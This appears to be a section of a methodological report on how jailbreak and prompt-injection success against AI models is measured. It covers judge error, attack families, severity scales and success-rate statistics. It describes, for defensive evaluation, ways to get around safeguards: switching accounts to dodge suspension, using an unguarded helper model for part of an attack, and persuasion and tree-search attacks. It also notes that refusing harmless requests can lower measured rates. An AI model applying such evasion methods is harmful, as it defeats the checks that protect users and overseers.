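Rollback is least realistic when the target can act, because deleting a turn does not undo actions such as sending an email. AJAR avoids this problem by simulating the results of tools. When Dou and Yang gave the target these simulated tools, X-Teaming's success rate fell from 76% to 55.5% of tasks, while that of another attack, ActorAttack, rose from 51% to 56%. They suggest that tool calls interrupt attacks that build up slowly through conversation. An attacker who hides a prompt injection in a web page usually cannot roll back either,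 because the conversation belongs to someone else.

Account monitoring can make rollback less useful to an attacker, even where users control the history. A rolled-back message disappears from what the model reads, but the publisher can still keep it in its logs. If the publisher suspends an account at the third refusal, the attacker from the earlier calculation has to get through all five turns with at most two refusals, and its chance of success falls from 40% to about 3%. Testers can run into such limits too, and Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* warns that providers may block accounts that generate too many harmful requests. If a developer exempts its own attacker from suspension, the test shows how well the model and classifiers resist attack but overstates how easily an ordinary customer could find the same jailbreak.

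An attacker with several accounts can get around this limit. If customers supply the history, the attacker can copy the conversation to a second account and continue from the turn where the first was suspended. The publisher would then have to recognise that the same attacker controls both accounts. Novikova and colleagues suggest that providers store refused exchanges, or a short summary of them, on the server and give these to the model or a monitor. This would remove much of the benefit of rollback, though it could also count against an innocent customer who reworded a clumsy question.

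Monitoring for refusals is less effective against people who copy a finished jailbreak. The final conversation about the publisher's novel has three messages and no refusals, so a customer who pastes those messages into a new account may never trigger the suspension rule.

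## What counts as a successful jailbreak

In the publisher's test, success is easy to judge because the chatbot either names the murderer or doesn't. Most forbidden requests have no single right answer. A reply about a dangerous process may be vague, wrong or limited to what is already in textbooks, and the judge still has to record a success or a failure. A strict judge and a lenient one can therefore report very different success rates for the same conversations. People also disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. In June 2026, SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic denied that a publicised jailbreak of Fable 5 was a real one.

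### Four questions about a reply

A judge can check whether the target complied, whether its answer was correct and detailed, whether it gave help that the attacker could not have found elsewhere, and whether the guarded target did the work itself. Suppose five customers each try to learn an ending from the publisher's chatbot.

| What happens | Did the chatbot comply? | Was the answer correct and detailed? | Was the help unavailable elsewhere? | Did the chatbot do the work itself? |
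|---|---|---|---|---|
| It promises to reveal the ending, then only praises the book | In tone only | No | No | Yes |
| It names the wrong character | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| It names the murderer in a novel whose ending is on a fan site | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| It lists the clues in an unpublished novel, and another AI model works out the murderer | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| It names the murderer in an unpublished novel | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

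A judge that checks only for a cooperative tone might count all five as successes, while one that requires a yes to every question would count only the last.

Compliance is the easiest of these to judge, and it shows whether the model's refusal training failed. But it is a weak measure of danger, because a model can agree to a request it cannot fulfil.

Correctness is much harder to judge. The publisher's judge can look up the murderer's name, but few people can check an answer about an advanced biological method, and a judge model may make the same mistakes as the target. Cunningham and colleagues counted a jailbreak as a full success if it produced answers to all eight test questions that were about as detailed as those the model would give without safeguards. This measures how much information the safeguards blocked, but not whether the answers were right, because a jailbroken model that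 repeats the unguarded model's errors would still pass.

In cybersecurity, a program can sometimes check whether a jailbreak succeeded. ExploitGym, one of the benchmarks in the Anvil tests, requires the target to exploit a past flaw in open-source software and read a protected marker, according to 智东西. If the target returns the marker, the attack almost certainly worked. Leaks of hidden reasoning are harder to judge because a model can reveal only part of its reasoning. Anthropic scored these leaks by how complete they were and counted only those above a preset threshold, so the count depends on the threshold chosen.

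### How automated judges go wrong

People cannot read every reply in a large campaign, so the judge is usually another language model. It receives the forbidden request, the target's reply and a set of scoring instructions, and returns a score or a verdict. It can mistakenly count a failed attempt as a jailbreak or miss a successful one.

Suppose an attacker makes 100,000 attempts on the publisher's chatbot and five succeed. The judge wrongly flags only 0.1% of the failures and misses 20% of the successes. On average, it will flag about 100 failures and four successes. The publisher would then see about 104 reported jailbreaks, of which about 100 are false, and a success rate roughly twenty times too high.

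The publisher can correct most of the judge's errors by having someone read the 104 flagged replies. But that person won't see the one success the judge missed, which is among the nearly 99,900 unflagged replies. A random check of 1,000 of those would have only about a 1% chance of including it. If the judge gives scores and not just verdicts, reading the highest-scoring unflagged replies would be a better use of the time.

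Missed successes matter most when there are few to find. If the attacker succeeded only once, there would be a 20% chance that the judge missed it and that the publisher, after discarding the false alarms, reported zero. With three successes and independent errors, the chance of missing all three would be 0.2³, or 0.8%. But the errors may well not be independent. If all three successes came from one method that produces replies in an unusual form, a judge that misclassifies that form could miss them all, and the chance of a false zero could again be close to 20%.

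False alarms distort the measured success rate less when the true rate is high. If the attacker succeeded in 8% of attempts, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would hardly change the result.

### The Italian institute's study

The study by the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence contains unusually good evidence on judge error, because its author, Nicola Franco, published results from two panels of judges. The institute posted a summary of the first version, *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), on June 15. Anthropic had suspended Fable 5 three days earlier, so the Fable 5 results describe the model before its suspension. A later version of *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* used new judges and added Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026.

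The 7,826 harmful requests fall into ten categories, ranging from insults and copyright infringement to malware and child exploitation. Franco used four families of attack. Tree search tries several versions of a prompt at once and develops the most promising. Iterative rewriting revises a prompt after each refusal. Persuasion rewords the request once to make it more persuasive, without seeing any reply. Static obfuscation applies fixed disguises, such as encodings. The attackers were open-weight models without safeguards, and they saw only the text the target returned.

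The table gives the later version's results, under its rule that at least four of the five judges must agree.

| Attack family | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 667 of 7,826 (8.52%) | 393 of 7,826 (5.02%) | 685 of 7,826 (8.75%) |
| Iterative rewriting | 333 of 4,346 (7.66%) | 177 of 3,766 (4.70%) | Not run |
| Persuasion | 235 of 7,826 (3.00%) | 33 of 7,826 (0.42%) | 597 of 7,826 (7.63%) |
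| Static obfuscation | 80 of 46,956 (0.17%) | 17 of 46,956 (0.04%) | Not run |

The percentages are shares of attempts. Tree search and persuasion made one attempt per request, so their percentages are also shares of requests. Static obfuscation tried six disguises on every request, so the 80 successes against Opus 4.8 could come from up to 1% of requests. Iterative rewriting covered only some of the requests. A software fault stopped it partway through Fable 5, and Franco abandoned it on Fable 5.1 because of the cost.

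Only tree search and persuasion were run in full against all three models. Across both attacks, 2.72% of attempts succeeded against Fable 5, 5.76% against Opus 4.8 and 8.19% against Fable 5.1, the newest of the three. Of the 55 subcategories, the one where these attacks succeeded most often was misinformation for Fable 5 (21.7%), phishing and ransomware for Opus 4.8 (26.7%) and psychological manipulation for Fable 5.1 (45.6%).

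These figures may overstate how much weaker Fable 5.1 is than Fable 5, because Franco attacked Fable 5.1 with a newer model. Franco considers the direction of the difference defensible but its size uncertain, and has not rerun the Fable 5 tests with the newer attacker. The tests also left out the output filters and monitoring of a finished product, so they show more about the models than about the services customers use.

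#### Refusals and the success rate

Fable 5 returned text in only 56.1% of the tree-search and persuasion attempts, compared with 91.0% for Opus 4.8 and 76.4% for Fable 5.1. An empty reply can never count as harmful. Among attempts that got a reply, tree search succeeded about equally often against Opus 4.8 (10.13%) and Fable 5 (9.74%), and somewhat more often against Fable 5.1 (12.07%). Persuasion success rates still differed widely, at 3.07% against Opus 4.8, 0.69% against Fable 5 and 9.50% against Fable 5.1.

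Franco concludes that Fable 5's advantage under tree search came largely from declining to engage. Declining is still protection, because an attacker who gets no reply gets no help, so 5.02% is the right figure for how often tree search worked. The success rate among answered attempts is useful for judging what might happen if Anthropic made Fable 5 less cautious, for example because it was turning away too many harmless requests.

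#### More iterations

Attackers usually succeeded early or not at all. In tree search, which had at most three steps, a little over half of the successes came at the first step (247 of 477 against Fable 5 and 364 of 670 against Fable 5.1), and few came at the third. The exact shares are uncertain because these totals do not match the 393 and 685 in the later version's main results, and 477 is the first version's count.

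This drop probably happened because each model was easy to break on a limited number of requests and much harder to break on the rest. The attacker was not running out of requests, since more than nine in ten were still unbroken after the first step. Franco concludes that further iterations bring an attacker little. That holds for the short searches in this study, but three steps are too few to show what an attacker could do in a session of 200 requests, the average length of Anvil's sessions in the hidden-reasoning tests.

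#### Three judges and then five

Franco scored replies in two stages. During an attack, a fast scorer rated each reply to give the attacker feedback. Afterwards, a panel of stronger models judged only the replies that the scorer had flagged as successes.

In the later version, the panel of five judges confirmed 3,217 of the 6,840 flagged attempts, or 47%. For iterative rewriting against Opus 4.8, the scorer flagged roughly 2,150 of 4,346 attempts, and the panel confirmed only 333 of those, or 15.5%.

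Iterative rewriting gives a scorer many chances to make a mistake. An attack could run for twelve rounds in eight parallel streams, producing up to 96 replies per request. A scorer that wrongly flagged just 0.1% of harmless replies would have about a 9% chance of raising at least one false alarm over 96 of them. The attacker also revises its prompts to raise the score, so it may learn to elicit harmless replies that the scorer flags as harmful.

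These false alarms can also hide real successes. The attack stopped as soon as the scorer flagged a success. If the panel then rejected that reply, the attempt counted as a failure, even though the attacker might have succeeded within a few more rounds. The panel also never saw the successful replies that the scorer missed. Franco therefore describes the published rates as lower bounds.

The first version of *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* used three judges and required two to agree. It reported 1,620 successes against Opus 4.8 and 702 against Fable 5. The later version reported 1,315 and 620 from the same number of attempts. Under tree search, the success rate fell from 11.51% to 8.52% for Opus 4.8 and from 6.10% to 5.02% for Fable 5. On child-safety requests, Opus 4.8's tree-search rate fell from 27.6% to 18.6%.

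One of the original three judges had confirmed 99–100% of the replies it was given. A reply therefore almost always needed only one of the other two votes to count as a jailbreak, which made the majority rule much weaker than it looked. The five later judges came from five different companies, and their confirmation rates were closer together but still varied widely. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Pro labelled 66.5% of the flagged replies harmful, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash labelled only 20.0% harmful.

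Franco kept every judge's verdict, so we can see what the results would have been under other rules. The table combines the results for tree search and persuasion.

| Rule | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version: at least two of three judges | 7.59% | 3.32% | Not tested |
| Later version: at least one of five | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| Later version: at least three of five | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
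| Later version: at least four of five | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Later version: all five | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

The rate for Opus 4.8 fell from 7.59% to 5.76% because Franco, besides changing the judges, also raised the threshold for success from a simple majority to four-fifths. The new judges were no stricter than the old ones, and under a simple majority they would have raised the rate to 8.68%. Successes of iterative rewriting against Fable 5 rose from 162 to 177 even with the higher threshold, so the new panel must have accepted some replies that the old one had rejected.

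Fable 5 ranks as the most robust model under every rule. The order of the other two depends on the rule. Opus 4.8 has the highest jailbreak rate when one or two votes are enough, and Fable 5.1 has the highest when a reply needs three or more. The loosest and strictest rules are the least informative. Nearly every flagged reply won at least one vote, so the loosest rule mostly measures how readily the fast scorer flagged replies. The strictest rule lets any one judge prevent a reply from counting as a jailbreak, and Gemini 3.8 Flash did this far more often than the other judges.

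Agreement among judges does not prove that they are right, because five models can make the same mistake. Franco read a random sample of the replies that all five judges had called harmful in persuasion attacks on Fable 5.1. About a fifth of them opened with a refusal, a warning or an educational framing and then supplied what the attacker had asked for. A person who read only the first lines would have marked these as judge errors. The sample was small, and Franco did not do a larger check by hand.

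The panel judged whether a reply was genuinely harmful, which covers whether the model complied and, in part, the substance of its reply. The panel did not consider whether the attacker could have found the same help elsewhere. That matters a great deal for malware but hardly at all for insults or propaganda, where the harm lies in the text itself. The 1,315 successes against Opus 4.8 therefore include both replies that would help a criminal and replies that are merely offensive.

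### When another model does part of the work

The number of successful jailbreaks in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests depended on whether attackers were allowed help from another model, a question no judge could have settled by reading the replies more carefully. 智东西 reports that Anthropic paired six tasks with four versions of its guarded models, making 24 combinations. Outside experts tried 22 of them and reported breaks in 11. Anthropic found from the records that in nine of the 11, the experts had used a helper model with weaker safeguards, or none, to write or run some of the attack code. Anthropic counts a break only if the guarded target carries out every step itself, so it excluded those nine, and the experts' success rate fell from 50% of the combinations they tried to 9%. Under the same rule, Anvil succeeded in all 24 combinations.

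The rule makes sense because, if an unguarded model writes the exploit, the guarded one may have contributed nothing important. A customer could ask the publisher's chatbot for a list of characters, have another AI model guess the murderer, and claim to have jailbroken the chatbot. The publisher would learn nothing about its safeguards and have nothing to fix. A strict rule also makes results easier to compare, because otherwise a team with a better helper model would seem to have found a more serious flaw.

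But criminals don't follow this rule and can use any model they can get. Their most effective method may be to give the easy or openly malicious steps to an unguarded model and only the hardest step to the strongest one. In the publisher's case, the chatbot might refuse to name the murderer in an unpublished novel but list all the clues, and another model could then work out the name. That would reveal the ending, which the other model could not have found alone. Testers who followed the rule would miss this weakness in the safeguards.

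The best way to decide whether a break should count is to run the helper model by itself. If it completes the task alone, the guarded model made no difference and Anthropic was right to exclude the break. If it succeeds only with the guarded model's help, the guarded model gave the attacker something useful. 智东西's account mentions no such comparison for the nine cases, so the number of breaks that should worry Anthropic could be from two to 11. The exclusion also makes the safeguards look stronger against human attackers and widens Anvil's lead over those attackers, which is a reason to publish both counts, as Anthropic did.

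If the experts did not know the rule when they started, the count of two remaining breaks also understates their ability. They would have had no reason to avoid helper models, and might have completed some of the nine tasks without them.

Anthropic's own products can also bring in a second model. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic's launch announcement, explains that on some topics the safeguards pass a user's request to the less capable Opus 4.8. Anthropic says Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks. An attacker who gets a harmful answer after such a switch has jailbroken the product without reaching the stronger model. This may be common. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026), the blogger paddo says that every successful break in Anthropic's published attack tests for Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model. Testers should therefore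 record which model produced each answer.

### Anthropic's draft severity scale

A yes-or-no count treats a jailbreak that reveals one harmless fact the same as one that produces a working cyberattack. After restoring access to Fable 5 in July 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of a scale for grading cyber jailbreaks. Quartz (2026) reported that Amazon, Microsoft and Google were among the partners working on the scale.

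The scale has four axes:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public jailbreak gets the full score. One that takes months of specialist work to find, or that a trusted reporter keeps secret, gets 0.

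The sum of the scores determines a level from 0 (informational) through low, medium and high to 4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Adding scores suits this kind of scale because, if each point on any axis tripled the risk, two more points would multiply it by nine, whichever axes they came from. A modest capability that anyone can use may therefore rank alongside a powerful one that only a few experts can reach.

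If capability gain scores zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated level 0, however broad, easy or well known it is. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that was disclosed in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw at that time, when no other tool could, would have been serious. A jailbreak that got a model to do the same today would score zero for capability gain, because the flaw is now well known and attackers can find it with any scanner.

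The lower score is a reasonable measure of what the attacker gained from that one answer, but a less convincing measure of the technique. A responsible researcher might choose Log4Shell for a demonstration because it is old and well known. If the same technique would also make the model find unknown flaws, level 0 would be far too low. Scorers therefore need to try the technique on harder tasks, or at least estimate what else it would make the model do, before they score it at level 0.

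Severity can rise over time too. A jailbreak scores 0 for discoverability while a researcher keeps it secret, and gets the full score once someone publishes it. The right score also depends on whether criminals have an automated system like Anvil, which might take a day to find a jailbreak that would take a human specialist months. Reports should therefore give a date with each severity level, as with each success rate.

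Anthropic treats the calculated level as a minimum. Assessors may raise it, for example if a jailbreak has produced a new critical vulnerability in common software, if the developer has no quick fix, or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous in combination with others. The lower score in the Log4Shell example is consistent with this rule because it comes from a new assessment against today's tools.

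This rule prevents a developer from calculating an embarrassing score and then arguing for a lower one. But the developer may also score the axes, and a zero for capability gain determines the result before the rule applies. Anthropic had used much the same reasoning when it considered the jailbreak found by Amazon's researchers minor because weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. An outside assessor would be most useful for checking that comparison with weaker models. The rule also provides no way to correct the formula when it rates a jailbreak too high, and overrating does harm, as the suspension of Fable 5 over a mild jailbreak showed.

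Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 already uses similar language, reporting no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak". If "critical" means the same there as in the draft scale, the statement covers only level 4, and testers could have found level 3 jailbreaks without contradicting it.

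## Success rates, attack budgets and the cost of a break

Testers who agree on which attempts succeeded can still report the result in different ways. They can give the share of attempts that succeeded, the share of tasks on which at least one attempt succeeded within the attack budget, or the number of requests or hours the attacker needed for the first success. The term "attack success rate" can mean either share. OpenAI's paper on GPT-Red uses it for the share of tasks in one experiment and the share of attempts in another.

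### Three measures of the same test

Suppose the publisher tests two versions of its chatbot, making 2,000 attempts to extract the ending of each of its 40 novels. In version A, every attempt has a 1 in 2,000 chance of success. In version B, 39 of the endings can't be extracted, but each attempt on the remaining novel has a 1 in 50 chance of success. With each version, the publisher should expect about 40 successes in 80,000 attempts.

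| Measure | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attempts that succeed | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Share of novels broken at least once in 2,000 attempts each | 63% | 2.5% |
| Average number of attempts before the first break on the weakest novel | 2,000 | 50 |

The two versions look equally robust by the share of attempts that succeed, but version B looks far better by the share of novels and far worse by the cost of a first break. The publisher should choose a measure based on what it is worried about. If customers want the ending of the particular novel they are reading, the share of novels matters most, and version B is safer. If a journalist could use any ending to embarrass the publisher, the cheapest break matters most, and version A is safer. The share of attempts is mainly useful for predicting how many attacks will succeed. If real attacks resemble the test, about 50 in 100,000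 would reveal an ending.

### What a failure rate of 0.05% means

In July 2026, OpenAI published a 0.05% failure rate for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is an average over all of GPT-Red's attempts at direct prompt injection in test environments that OpenAI had kept out of training. The GPT-Red paper defines a direct prompt injection as an attack in the user's own message that tries to override the developer's instructions. In many of these tests, the model has to keep a PIN secret or follow a formatting rule, and a program checks whether it did.

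If the attempts were independent and each had a 0.05% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in n attempts would be 1 − 0.9995ⁿ, or about 39% for 1,000 attempts and 99% for 10,000. An automated attacker can easily make 10,000 attempts, so a defense that fails only 0.05% of the time would provide little protection against a persistent one.

But real attempts vary in how likely they are to succeed. In version B of the publisher's chatbot, all the successes behind the 0.05% average come from one weak novel. Two hundred attempts on that novel would have a 98% chance of at least one success, while 10,000 attempts on any other novel would all fail. OpenAI's announcement does not give the number of successes on each task, which a reader would need to tell whether GPT-5.6 Sol is more like version A or version B.

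The simple calculation can be far from reality, as it was for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. According to figures VentureBeat took from Anthropic's February 2026 system card, a single prompt-injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model was operating a computer through its graphical interface, with extended thinking on and no safeguards. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, an attacker would have an 86% chance of success after ten attempts and near certainty after 200. The measured rate was only 78.6% after 200 attempts, most likely because some scenarios were easy to break and others were very hard.

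With safeguards on, the success rate after 200 attempts was 57.1%, compared with 78.6% without them. These percentages equal 8/14 and 11/14, so the test may have included as few as 14 scenarios. The 21-point difference would then come from only three scenarios and be rather uncertain. In a restricted coding environment, none of the 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 succeeded, even without safeguards, so a single success rate for the model would have been close to meaningless.

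Real attempts are not independent either, because an attacking agent learns from its failures. OpenAI tested an attacker with and without access to the results of its earlier tries, allowing the same number of queries in both cases. The attacker broke a larger share of the tasks when it could see those results, and the advantage was greatest when it could make many queries. So the simple calculation can underestimate an adaptive attacker's success on tasks it can break and overestimate it on tasks it cannot.

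"Attempt" can also mean different things. GPT-Red can test drafts on the target before it submits a final attack, so if only the final attack counts, 1,000 attempts could involve many thousands of messages. Testers face the same choice when they decide whether to count the discarded branches of a conversation.

### One model, many rates

OpenAI published several other results for GPT-5.6, and they range from 0% to nearly 50%.

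| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Human attacks from a 2025 contest, sent again unchanged | 0% |
| GPT-Red's direct prompt injections | 0.05% |
| GPT-Red's new indirect prompt injections in the contest's scenarios | Under 4% |
| Recorded direct attacks of one type that an early GPT-Red had discovered | 4.1% |
| Strong attacks, datasets and a whole type of task that OpenAI kept out of training | 11% to nearly 50% |

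The highest rates come from a deliberately difficult test. For part of it, OpenAI measured how often each of GPT-Red's attacks worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. OpenAI says ambiguous tests and scoring errors can keep any model from a perfect score, so some of the failures are probably not real. The contest scenarios also left out the protections around the model in a finished product, so real attackers should succeed less often.

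The 0% success rate is weaker evidence of robustness than it looks, because people wrote those attacks for other models and nobody revised them after seeing GPT-5.6's replies. When GPT-Red wrote new attacks for the same kind of scenario, some of them worked.

These rates are all correct, but GPT-5.6's 0.05% covers only one kind of attack, which the model was trained on. The results in the last row are a better guide to unfamiliar attacks, though they are probably pessimistic.

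### Measuring the cost of a break

A success rate becomes less useful when the attacker nearly always succeeds. Anvil completed 95% of its cybersecurity tasks, so a developer that improved its safeguards might see hardly any change in the rate, but could still see that each break had become more expensive.

Anthropic used a measure of this kind for the classifiers that keep a model's hidden reasoning from users. It counted how many requests Anvil had to send before half of its sessions produced a substantial leak. 智东西 gives the results for an early version of the classifiers and for the version current in November 2026.

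| Model | Early version | Current version | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 2,631 requests | 9,003 requests | 3.4 times |
| Fable 5.1 | 1,254 requests | 3,764 requests | 3.0 times |

智东西 does not make clear whether the request counts are per session or for all 79 sessions in the test library combined. If they are combined totals, the figure for Opus 5.5's classifiers rose from about 33 requests per session to about 114. Either way, the new figure is 3.4 times the old one. Each session also started with a strategy that had worked before, so the counts leave out the requests needed to find one. A criminal starting from nothing would probably need more requests, while one who had bought a working strategy might need about as many as Anvil.

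In the cybersecurity tests, Anthropic compared the same tasks with safeguards on and off. The comparison is useful because a long cyberattack takes many messages even without safeguards. 智东西 reports that most tasks took 100 to 1,000 messages without safeguards and 1,000 to 10,000 with them. The largest increase was 28-fold, but the ranges suggest that about tenfold was more typical.

How much protection a 28-fold increase provides depends on whether a person or a program is sending the messages. Suppose an attack takes 100 messages without safeguards and 2,800 with them. A person who spends two minutes on each message would need about three hours without safeguards and 93 hours with them, and many people would give up. A program might need only a few more hours and a slightly larger budget. Anvil took between half an hour and three and a half hours to find its first break in each of 24 combinations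 of task and guarded model.

#### The first break

Anvil found its first substantial leak of hidden reasoning after 435 requests, while the human experts needed about 102,200. This comparison is the basis for the Chinese headline that Anvil found a serious flaw with 1/235 of the requests people needed.

The number of requests needed for a first success depends heavily on luck. If every request had the same chance of success, two equally good attackers would differ by a factor of 235 or more in just under 1% of comparisons. Anvil was therefore very probably more efficient than the experts, but under the same assumption the 95% confidence interval for the true efficiency ratio would run from about 6 to about 9,000. The number of tasks broken with the same number of requests is a steadier measure. After about 102,200 requests, when the experts had just found their first leak, Anvil had succeeded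 on at least 38 of its 76 tasks.

The number of requests is also a poor measure of human effort. The experts took more than 27 hours to find their first leak. They averaged roughly one request per second if the total was not much more than 27 hours, so they must have scripted most of their requests or worked in parallel. Requests sent in bulk cost little, whereas a Claude session has to reason about each of Anvil's requests, which costs money. The gap in total cost could therefore be much smaller than the gap in requests.

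For this reason, it helps to measure the resources an attacker uses as well as what it sends. OpenAI did this when it set GPT-Red and an ordinary GPT-5.5 to steal data from a coding agent in ten scenarios. It ran each attacker three times and plotted the number of scenarios broken against the total text the attacker had processed or written. The two made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red went on to break harder ones. With a small budget, the attackers would have looked equally good, and a single figure at a large budget would not have shown how similar they were at first.

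### Sessions that never succeed

Some sessions use up their budget without breaking the safeguards, so nobody knows how many more messages they would have needed. Leaving these sessions out can make stronger safeguards look weaker. Suppose the publisher runs ten sessions against an old classifier and ten against a new one, with a limit of 1,000 messages per session.

| | Old classifier | New classifier |
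|---|---|---|
| Sessions that succeeded | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Messages needed in each successful session | 50, 100, 200, 300, 400, 700 | 80, 160, 330 |
| Average for successful sessions only | 292 | 190 |
| Messages by which half of all sessions had succeeded | 400 | More than 1,000 |

The new classifier halved the number of successful sessions, from six to three, but the average number of messages per successful session fell from 292 to 190 because only the easiest sessions still succeeded. Counting each failed session as 1,000 messages would give a better average, but it would still be too low, since some of those sessions might have needed 5,000 messages or might never have succeeded.

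The point at which half of all sessions have succeeded avoids this problem. For the old classifier, it stays at 400 messages whether the four failures would have needed 1,001 messages or a million. If fewer than half succeed, the publisher can report only that the figure is above the limit. Anthropic's figures for hidden reasoning also use this halfway point, but they avoid the problem only if the failed sessions were counted in the total. 智东西 does not say whether they were.

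Sessions can also end early for technical reasons. Suppose one of the four failures against the old classifier was a crash after 250 messages. Counting it as a full failure assumes the attack would never have succeeded, while dropping it ignores the 250 messages the classifier withstood. The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when patients leave a trial early, counts the session for as long as it ran.

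Seven of the ten sessions were unbroken at message 250, and six were running after the crash. The attacker broke one of these at message 300, leaving five, and another at message 400, leaving four. The estimated share still unbroken is therefore 7/10 × 5/6 × 4/5, or about 47%, so the attacker would have broken about 53% of sessions by then. The method works only if the reason for stopping a session is unrelated to its chance of success. If the publisher stops sessions that look hopeless for the attacker, the estimate will make its chatbot look weaker than it is.

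### The same model in different subjects

Developers guard against some kinds of misuse much more heavily than others. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that works with AI companies to find and fix jailbreaks, measures how long its own experts take to break a model. According to Davies in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk probably given in late 2025, the institute needed about five hours to find a jailbreak for the biological misuse that one model's developer had specifically protected against, and about ten minutes for other harmful requests to the same model.

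An average over all subjects would describe neither result well. A system card that covers mainly biology could truthfully report strong safeguards while users post offensive replies from the same model. Davies attributes the difference to companies' targeted investment, for example in separate classifiers. Times also varied between different companies' latest models, from about half an hour to about five hours.

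Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric", and another comparison in the talk shows why. The institute broke one model in about ten minutes and another, released six months later, in more than seven hours. The second break took about forty times as long, but for the older model the experts used a public attack they already knew. The ten minutes therefore include almost no time spent finding an attack, which probably took up most of the seven hours. If someone published the newer attack, the next person might also need only ten minutes to break the newer model.

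These times are about a year old and come from skilled people, so they should not serve as estimates of how long current models would withstand attack. The variation between subjects is more likely to have persisted, because developers still build classifiers for particular subjects such as biology and cybersecurity.

### What a success rate leaves out

An attacker can achieve a high success rate by repeating one trick. Suppose two attackers each get the publisher's chatbot to reveal a novel's ending in 50 of 1,000 attempts. One uses the same trick on the same novel every time, while the other uses twelve tricks on twenty novels. Both have a 5% success rate, but the publisher could stop the first attacker with a single fix. A useful report would also describe how much of the forbidden material the attacks covered, how varied they were, and how closely they resembled what a real attacker could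 send.

OpenAI used varied defenders in GPT-Red's training partly to keep it from relying on one trick. To check whether this worked, OpenAI trained an early version against nine defenders, then took attacks that had succeeded against one defender and tried them on the other eight. The attacks did not always succeed on the other defenders, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each model's weaknesses.

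Excluding attacks that are unrealistic or give the user nothing new can lower the success rate but make it more informative. In its jailbreak training, OpenAI rejects attacks that don't look like a plausible conversation with a user. It also rejects attacks that already contain the forbidden information and only ask the model to translate or reword it, because the user would learn nothing new. Without these rules, GPT-Red's successes could have included many that were of no use to a criminal.

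OpenAI says GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks, multi-turn attacks and attacks that use images. A low success rate for GPT-Red in those areas would therefore be weaker evidence of robustness than a low rate for text-based prompt injection.

A success rate also doesn't measure the effect on ordinary users, because a developer can lower the rate by making the model refuse more harmless requests. OpenAI says its tests of GPT-5.6 found that the extra robustness had not increased unnecessary refusals or reduced general ability.

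Some published results give only a ranking. Anthropic states in its June 2026 system card that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. This means the model did better than those tested before it, but an attacker might still be able to break it within hours.

### What a published rate should state

Anyone who publishes a success rate or a cost figure should also state:

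- the version of the model, the date of the test and the safeguards that were switched on;
- which model or people carried out the attack, what feedback they received and which strategies they started with;
- the number of tasks, their subjects and how the testers chose them;
- what counted as one attempt, and whether the total includes drafts and discarded messages;
- what counted as a success, and who or what judged it;
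- whether the rate is a share of attempts or of tasks, with the number of successes on each task;
- the attack budget for each task, and ideally the results at several smaller budgets;
- how the testers counted sessions that failed or stopped early;
- how often the same safeguards blocked harmless requests.

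## What a claim of zero successes states, and how such claims have fared

A zero-success claim is a developer's statement that a given amount of testing found no jailbreak of a given kind. In January 2026, after more than 1,700 hours of attacks on its new classifiers, Anthropic wrote that "no red-teamer has yet discovered a universal jailbreak". In the September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic wrote that it had "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak". Both statements describe past testing, but most readers want to know how the next attacker will do.

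### The parts of a claim

The publisher might announce that a week of testing found no way to get an ending out of its chatbot. To judge this claim, a reader would need the same details as for a published success rate, such as the chatbot's version and the feedback the attackers received, as well as the reason the testers stopped. The table gives the main details for three of Anthropic's tests, none of which found a universal jailbreak.

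| | First classifiers (results published February 2025) | Later classifiers (January 2026) | Cybersecurity safeguards (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with prototype classifiers | The final version of Constitutional Classifiers++ | Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 |
| Attackers | 183 active bounty participants | Human red-teamers | Two outside expert teams |
| Attack budget | Over 3,000 hours | Over 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts | Over 225 hours and 42,000 requests |
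| Scope | Ten forbidden questions about weapons of mass destruction | Eight such questions | Cybersecurity tasks |
| What would have counted | One jailbreak that drew detailed answers to all ten | One attack that drew answers to all eight, about as detailed as an unguarded model's | One method that worked on several tasks |

Developers often test one version of a system and release another. The prototype that the bounty participants attacked refused too many harmless questions and cost too much to run, so Anthropic built a cheaper version that refused less. To check that the new version was about as robust, the company tested it with 10,000 automatically written attacks. Of these, 4.4% succeeded, compared with 86% when the model had no classifiers. That is good evidence that the new classifiers worked, but people had not yet spent 3,000 hours attacking them, as they had with the prototype.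 Anthropic's report on its ASL-3 safeguards, its stricter protections for more capable models, likewise covers large-scale human tests of earlier classifiers and tests of the ones the company was about to release.

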